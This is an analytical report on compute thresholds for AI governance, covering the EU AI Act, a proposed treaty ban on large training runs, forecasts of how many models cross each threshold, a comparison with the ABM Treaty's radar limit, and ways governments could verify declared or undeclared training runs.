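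Every threshold in the table except the ban at 10²⁴ lets the developer build the model if it meets the conditions. A regulator can therefore use such a threshold as a filter, examining the models that cross it and concluding that some are harmless. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute only in this way. A filter set too low mostly creates extra paperwork and takes up officials' time, while a ban set too low prevents useful models from being built, so nobody can examine them. If a ban is set too high, it fails to prevent the harm it was meant to stop, whereas a regulator can still act on a dangerous model that falls below a filter.

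### The reasons for choosing compute

Legislators would ideally limit what a model can do, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, because it has to reserve chips, choose the model's size and assemble the training text before training starts. Erben and colleagues think a developer would normally know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that the model will cross a compute threshold.

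Two people can also calculate a model's training compute independently, which is harder to do with a judgement about whether the model is dangerous. Outsiders may be able to check the figure from records of chip use without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

Another attraction of a compute threshold is that, if set high, it exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. The institute estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $10 million and one of 10²⁶ about $100 million. This rate is consistent with a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a fixed threshold protects small developers less as chips improve,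 because each dollar buys more operations every year.

A compute threshold is of little use unless compute is related to capability. The main evidence for that relation comes from scaling laws, which relate compute to a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text it has not seen. The relation is close to a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by roughly the same percentage, if the developer increases the parameters and the training text in the right proportions. Epoch AI data on 231 language models, which Erben and colleagues reproduce, show the same broad trend across the field.

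The link from loss to useful abilities is less predictable. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models could do almost no arithmetic, but performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that the jumps may still matter in practice, because a wrong answer can be useless however close it is.

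Erben and colleagues conclude that compute helps predict a model's average score over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. Compute therefore suits the EU's purpose of finding the most capable general-purpose models, but is much less suitable for a law against one particular danger. Two models with the same compute may differ greatly in how well they answer questions about making a pathogen, for example.

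Gupta and Reddie take this objection further. The American executive order justified its threshold by the risk of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it selected models by size. The Ukrainian army was using models with only millions of parameters, on modest chips, to real military effect. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is far above the compute needed to train such models. Gupta and Reddie would rather test models directly for weapons-related abilities and keep updating the tests.

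Their examples show that compute is a poor guide to whether an AI system is useful as a weapon. They are a weaker objection to a threshold for general-purpose models, because a small targeting system is a different kind of product that a separate law can cover. Direct tests would measure the danger better, but they need a finished model. They could therefore replace compute in a law on releasing models, but not in a treaty meant to stop people from training them.

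### The Joint Research Centre's study

Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the project was done in close collaboration with the AI Office and informed the Commission's guidelines. But the conclusions are those of outside experts, and the study states that they are not necessarily the Commission's.

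The paper concludes that training compute is the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before release, because the alternatives do worse on the qualities a regulator needs. But it argues that the link between pre-training and capability has weakened, partly because developers now gain more from post-training and from the compute a model uses while answering. Better methods also keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed threshold cannot track a fixed level of capability. The paper instead recommends using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time.

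For that purpose, they consider 10²⁵ FLOP too low and advise the EU to move to 10²⁶. They argue that the lower threshold covers earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that officials can examine only so many models thoroughly. This argument is largely about workload and does not show that a model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is safe. They also say that the relationship between capability and risk is poorly understood.

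### How many models cross the lines

By the end of 2023, Epoch AI's database held four models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how fast that number would grow. They projected that the world's total computing for AI would grow at a median rate of 4.1 times a year, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided this share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest accounted for about 90% of training compute.

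The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

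Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. This is a weak test because they built the method using data from those years. The totals also differ from the number of models the EU will regulate. Some models are available only outside Europe, and image or video generators may not count as general-purpose, but a company that modifies someone else's model may also have to comply.

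By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. This was close to the forecast, since a straight line between the forecasts for the ends of 2024 and 2025 gives 34 at that point. Two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. It was plausible that seven models would be above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of the year, but the list is too early to show whether they were.

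The count is uncertain because many developers do not publish the inputs to either formula. Epoch AI rates only 9 of its 33 entries as high-precision and 10 as speculative, and it lists another 22 models that might exceed the threshold. It estimates some models' compute from their test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when it was tried on models with known compute. Twelve of the 33 entries have estimates no more than 2.2 times the threshold.

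Whether a model reaches the threshold can be a close judgement, as with Inflection-2.5. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, just below the threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI listed it at 10²⁵ anyway, because it outperformed an earlier model from the same company that had used that much. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, according to the text on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website, so an official count should eventually replace such estimates.

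Forecasts for later years differ more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ at the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning project 24. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Erben and colleagues' projection for models above 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 is much less precise, ranging from 25 to 2,007.

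If the EU wants to watch only the top 10 to 20 models, even a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would soon cover too many, since the median forecast is for more than 20 models above it by the end of 2026. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far. In their median forecast, it covered a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The drawback is that a developer planning a model could not be sure whether the threshold would cover it.

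### Choosing a number for a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute could not base the threshold for its ban on a known danger point because, as its team writes, "nobody knows" how much compute would produce superintelligence or an AI able to automate AI research. Scaling laws cannot answer this, because they predict only loss, and only for fixed methods and data. The ABM Treaty's negotiators had a missile-defence radar, the MSR, as a benchmark, but the institute had only models that it considered safe in this respect. It set the threshold below the compute used to train the largest of them. Under the ban, training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal.

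The team's main argument for such a low figure is caution, because it believed that the leading models might already be close to some dangerous abilities. It also expected any treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. The team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP two years after the proposal would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of the proposal.

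These arguments support a low threshold, but caution alone would justify 10²³ FLOP as well as 10²⁴. The reason not to go lower is the value of the models people would lose, which the team does not try to estimate. The team calls the figures its best guess, says it is not tied to them, and describes the ban as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins.

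The practical constraints are somewhat firmer. The team set the monitoring threshold at 10²² FLOP so that hobbyists and ordinary computer users would not cross it by accident. The team acknowledges that a ban with a higher threshold would be easier to enforce, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips.

The draft treaty would also require monitoring of groups of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. The team calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. That assumes each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second without a break. At 40% of that speed, the run would take five years.

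## How far does the comparison between the two thresholds hold?

Training-compute thresholds are calculated similarly to the radar limit but differ in two ways that affect enforcement. A radar keeps its power and antenna area for as long as it stands, whereas training compute is the total used over a training run, which ends. The compute needed for a given AI ability also falls every year, while the physics of searching the sky did not change during the treaty's thirty years.

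Writers on AI agreements often draw on arms control, but none appears to have compared compute thresholds with the radar limit in any detail. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an early general study, reviews the ABM Treaty as one of many agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites the treaty's withdrawal clause, and AMC Insights (2026) cites the treaty's rule against interfering with the other side's satellites and sensors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws lessons from the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban.

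*If you can't trust then verify* describes a more common analogy, which likens AI chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon. Both are scarce, so a government could in principle track them. But a bomb uses up its fissile material, while a developer can train one model after another on the same chips. Counting a country's chips therefore shows how fast it could train models, but gives little information about how many it has trained or how large they are.

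### What the two measures have in common

Each measure is a product of inputs that can substitute for one another: power and antenna area for a radar, chips and training time for an AI model. Outsiders can estimate these inputs at least roughly without observing the dangerous ability itself.

Each measure also leaves out part of what determines performance. The treaty's definition of potential ignored receiver noise and losses, which made a difference of at most a factor of 2.4 in published estimates for one group of modern radars. A compute threshold ignores training methods and the quality of the training text, and by most estimates, improvements in these reduce the compute needed for a given ability by more than a factor of 2.4 in a single year. Compute is therefore a much rougher proxy than power times area, at least when a regulator compares models from different years.

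Both radar power-aperture and training compute have diminishing returns. A tenfold increase in a radar's power-aperture product multiplies its search range by about 1.8, and a tenfold increase in training compute lowers a model's prediction error by a roughly constant percentage. Small excesses over either threshold and small measurement errors therefore matter little. The two standard ways of calculating training compute give results that differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. A radar that exceeded the treaty limit by that factor would have gained about 9% in range. If better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance threefold a year, they reduce it by a factor of 1.4 in about four months.

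A radar's range is easier to interpret than a model's prediction error. An engineer in 1972 could turn a power-aperture product into a detection range, and then into the number of seconds left for an interceptor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers it a major challenge to relate a model's prediction error to its real abilities. In the institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) write that they would have preferred to limit abilities directly if anyone could confidently predict them.

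Both rules set a single cutoff on a continuous quantity, but fewer radars were close to their limit than AI models are to theirs. Of the ten radars compared earlier, only the MSR, whose size set the limit, was within a factor of four of it. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified above the EU threshold by mid-2025, 12 exceeded it by no more than a factor of 2.2. Early-warning radars and ship radars did different jobs, which required very different sizes. AI developers sell similar products at many scales, and each generation of models fills gaps left by the previous one. An error of a given size is therefore much more likely to change a model's legal status than a radar's.

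### A standing object and a finished activity

One government could measure the other's radar and check the result a year later. If the radar violated the treaty, its owner could restore compliance by dismantling it, as the Soviet Union eventually agreed to do at Krasnoyarsk.

The file of parameters that training produces does not record how much compute the training used. Someone who obtains the file can count the parameters but not the tokens on which the developer trained them. A model with 400 billion parameters would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if its developer used one trillion tokens and 3.6 × 10²⁵ if it used fifteen trillion, and these totals fall on either side of the EU threshold. The developer can also copy the file. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Closing the data centre at that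 point would not undo the violation.

The closest equivalent of a radar's potential is the speed of a computing cluster, which is its number of chips multiplied by the speed of each. Erben and colleagues report that the 2023 US executive order required companies to disclose clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. Because the order counted the theoretical maximum, a company could not escape the rule by running its chips slowly. The ABM Treaty had left the equivalent question about radars open.

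A training-compute threshold, however, restricts one use of a cluster and leaves the cluster lawful. The ABM Treaty banned an oversized radar even if nobody switched it on, unless an exception applied. A large data centre can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on experiments rather than on final training runs or serving users. Someone who knew the exact size of OpenAI's data centres would have greatly overestimated the size of its final training runs by assuming that they took up all the available time.

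The warning time is also shorter for AI data centres than it was for radars. American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar about three years before they expected its exterior to be complete. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. He recommends letting members leave an AI treaty on four months' notice, so that they could still stay ahead if a country outside the treaty started building such a site. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, a small part of the time needed to build a large radar. A country that already has a suitable data centre could start a forbidden training run without building anything.

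### What a 100-megawatt site could train

Suppose satellite images of the cooling equipment and the substation suggest that a data centre draws 100 megawatts. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site holds about 70,000 chips. With the peak speed and utilisation assumed in the previous section, together they perform

70,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

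At that rate the site reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, in about 41 days. It reaches the EU's 10²⁵ in four days and the draft treaty's 10²⁴ in ten hours. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 83 days at 20% utilisation and about 28 days at 60%. The power per chip is also uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses about one kilowatt, which would mean 100,000 chips and 29 days to reach 10²⁶.

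These figures set an upper bound on what a developer could have trained at the site. If earlier images show that it opened three weeks ago, no one can have trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP there, even at 60% utilisation. After a year of operation at 40% utilisation, the bound is about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Overhead images cannot show whether the developer used this capacity for one very large model, eight models of 10²⁶ FLOP each, or none.

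An analyst could learn more from photographs of a large radar than from photographs of a data centre, because an antenna of that size exceeded the treaty limit at almost any useful power. A picture of a 100-megawatt data centre shows that it could cross every threshold now in force, but so could many ordinary commercial sites.

Smaller sites can also cross the thresholds if they run long enough. The table uses one kilowatt and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip. The descriptions of cooling equipment come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

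| Chips | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

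Analysts recognise a large data centre mainly by its cooling. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment usually found beside much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one open study in which a computer program that classified satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed four, all between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this study alone, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that deliberate concealment would make detection harder at any size.

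If the figure is roughly right, imagery works much better for a threshold of 10²⁶ than for one of 10²⁴. A site too small to stand out would need most of a year or longer to reach 10²⁶ with these chips, whereas developers typically train for two to six months. A site with 1,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ in a month. Faster and more efficient chips will shorten all these times.

Even a site that stands out may not be the kind verifiers are looking for. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, which draw power around the clock as data centres do. The ABM Treaty's verifiers had far fewer large radars to examine, and a large phased array is hard to mistake for anything else.

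### Checking a declared total

Officials enforcing the EU's AI Act can obtain information that the ABM Treaty never required either government to give. The developer of a general-purpose model must document the model's training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use, and provide the relevant information on request. Erben and colleagues consider two ways a developer could violate the rules, by reporting less compute than it used or by not reporting a large training run at all.

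Officials could check a reported total by comparing the calculation based on the model with one based on the hardware and a third based on energy use. Calculations made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible. This test is coarse for a law in which a factor of two or three can decide whether the extra duties apply. It also relies on the developer's figures, so false but consistent figures would pass.

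Cloud companies, which rent out chips, could provide independent evidence of how much computation a training run used. They already record how many chips a customer used and for how long, for billing, and they know how the chips were connected. Tens of thousands of chips on one fast network suggest a large training run. But these records mostly give an upper limit, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. They are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and EU officials cannot simply demand records from the roughly 75% of data centres that are outside Europe.

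### Finding a run that nobody declared

To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must to prevent money laundering. The American order of 2023, since revoked, included a basic version of this rule for foreign customers. Officials could also keep a register of large clusters, using company announcements, chip sales and satellite images. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in just over eight days. Officials could use the register to decide which companies to question, and whistleblowers inside those companies could tell them about the training itself.

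Test scores offer a further clue, because a model that does unusually well for its reported compute may have used more. Similarly, an eavesdropper could calculate a radar's potential from its signal without knowing the power or the antenna area separately. But the radar calculation followed from physics, whereas an estimate from test scores depends on how efficient training methods were at the time. A surprisingly high score may mean that the report was dishonest or that the training method was better, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

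The most reliable solution would be chips that log their own activity for inspectors. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology was not yet available and would need governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers to cooperate. Harack and colleagues were more hopeful, concluding in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that with serious effort governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, partly by installing special verification hardware.

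AI verifiers have one advantage that radar verifiers lacked, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and their essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had located the buildings that housed only 15% of the total, although that search covered only large sites. Tracking chips from the factory would keep the number of unlocated chips from growing, but governments would still have to find the ones already sold.

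Baker's history supports starting with an incomplete system. In nuclear arms control, the strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failure, and each followed a weaker predecessor. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites and other sensors under the 1972 treaties, and accepted on-site inspections only in later agreements. But some early systems failed badly. International inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

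Daley is more doubtful that better technology will make agreement easier. A rival could use logs of chip use to check whether a run stayed below a threshold, but could also learn from them how quickly a country could mobilise its computers and which sites do military work. A government that fears this will restrict the logs, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads its rival to demand more access. The radar limit largely avoided this problem because each side could photograph the other's radars without permission, and the photographs revealed little that the owner could otherwise have kept secret.

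He also argues that governments, not engineers, decide how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year for a complete test ban and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismology, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. Supporters of a compute threshold will face similar arguments about how large an undeclared run must be before verification has to detect it.

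### How quickly each number goes out of date

The search equation was as accurate in 2002 as in 1972, so a radar still needed the same energy to find the same warhead in the same patch of sky. But radars of a given power-aperture product became more useful for missile defence over that period, because computers improved and other sensors directed them to targets.

For AI, the equivalent relation between compute and ability changes each year as developers find better methods and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of this rate. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that efficiency improved about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Their figure is not directly comparable with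 the others because it measures the computation needed to run a model, not the training computation that a threshold counts.

Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. Its headline figure is an average across these levels, using weights the author chose by judgement.

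The table shows what each rate would imply if it continued. The last column gives the compute needed two years later to match a model that originally took 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, halving every 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
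| Amodei | 4 times | 1.7 years | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, higher possibility | 10 times | 1 year | 10²⁴ |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, highest | 60 times | 7 months | 3 × 10²² |

The bottom row is a poor forecast because a short burst of catching up may not last two years. But even the lowest rate in the table would quickly make a fixed threshold obsolete by arms control standards. The Aegis SPY-1A ship radar had about an eighth of the permitted power-aperture product. If radars had improved threefold a year, it would have matched the searching power of a radar at the limit in less than two years.

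Algorithmic efficiency may improve more slowly for small training runs, because some methods help mainly in large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency at 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled about every 13 months, and that nearly all of this gain came from the adoption of the transformer, the design modern language models use. A ban that kept everyone to small runs might therefore slow the fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance. But 10¹⁸ FLOP is a millionth of the ban threshold in the draft treaty, and efficiency may improve at a quite different rate near that threshold.

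### Compute outside the final training run

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* finds that OpenAI's flagship model GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on improving the model after pre-training. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and another such step would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP.

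This weakens the ranking of models by compute, but it does not show that OpenAI needed less compute overall. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. It also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale up the later stages of training. Erben and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that developers could keep reusing old base models and improving them with little compute. They think this would make compute thresholds completely ineffective, but they saw no sign of it when they wrote.

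A model can also perform better if it does more computation while answering, for example by working through a problem at length or comparing several attempts. Training compute does not include this extra computation. The treaty's definition likewise ignored the range a radar can gain by scanning more slowly, but an approaching warhead limits how slowly the radar can scan. Many uses of AI have no such deadline, so a user can often let the model compute for longer.

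Hardware is becoming better suited to running AI models. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, chip capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in one year, while general computing capacity grew 2.6 times. These figures describe what the chips could do, not how their owners divided them between training and use. Erben and colleagues argue that computation by users falls outside a threshold for developers, but that running a model should count when a developer does it to produce training material. That is reasonable for deciding who must report a model, but it means the report will not show how capable the model may become when a user with a large budget runs it.

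### Revise, supplement or limit the hardware

Supporters of compute thresholds answer that governments can change the number. The ABM Treaty's figure of three million stayed the same for thirty years, but the AI Act provides for updates, and Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, with a permanent expert body following developments in between. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have its members meet at least once a year to discuss changing its thresholds.

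Whether a threshold should be raised or lowered depends on its purpose. The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to cover only the largest models would need to rise from 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10²⁷ in two years. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell threefold a year, a threshold meant to cover that level would need to fall to about 10²⁵ over the same period. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of almost 200.

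Raising the threshold is easy for a regulator that wants only to watch the largest developers. Lowering it is harder, because it brings in older models that nobody considers dangerous, and because smaller runs need smaller sites. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ would have to drop to 10²³ after about two years to keep the same abilities out of reach. A site with 100 chips could reach that total in a month, and by the estimates above it would have no distinctive features on a satellite image, so imagery could not be used to verify the lower limit.

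The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would also restrict research, to slow the decline in the computation needed to train a capable AI system. In training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, monitors would accept only methods that existed before the agreement. This could keep the threshold useful for much longer. But research on better methods doesn't need a large building, and the institute acknowledges that the restrictions would be harder to verify if AI systems able to do such research became widespread.

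Additional criteria can cover capable models that fall below the threshold, and the AI Act already lets the Commission designate them. Erben and colleagues discuss scores on standard tests, which measure ability more directly. But these scores exist only after training, depend on how the tester phrases the questions, and can be too low if a developer trains the model to do badly. They also consider a limit on training cost. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold would correspond to about $7 million, but that figure would need adjusting for the falling price of computation and for better methods, and companies could argue about which salaries and experiments to include.

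A limit on hardware would be closest to the radar rule. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would cap processing speed as well as training compute. Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Anthony Aguirre proposes 10²⁰. If the caps applied to a site's theoretical maximum speed, the 100-megawatt site, at 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, would exceed the first but not the second. Inspectors could check such a limit at any time because the hardware would still be there.

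A speed cap mainly delays developers. A cluster at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation can still reach 10²⁶ FLOP in nine and a half months. That delay would be useful, and the radar limit also offered delay, but the delay from a speed cap shrinks as the compute needed for a given ability falls. A limit on each site would also not by itself limit a training run, because developers can divide the run among several clusters. OpenAI's chief system architect said the company did this, in remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*.

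Hardware limits would also affect far more lawful activity than the radar limit did. In 1972 the National Security Council staff could accept exceptions for space tracking and verification because each country needed only a few such radars. Companies need large clusters to serve customers as well as to train models, so a low cap would restrict ordinary business. An exception for serving customers would require inspectors to check what each cluster was doing, since the same chips can also train models.
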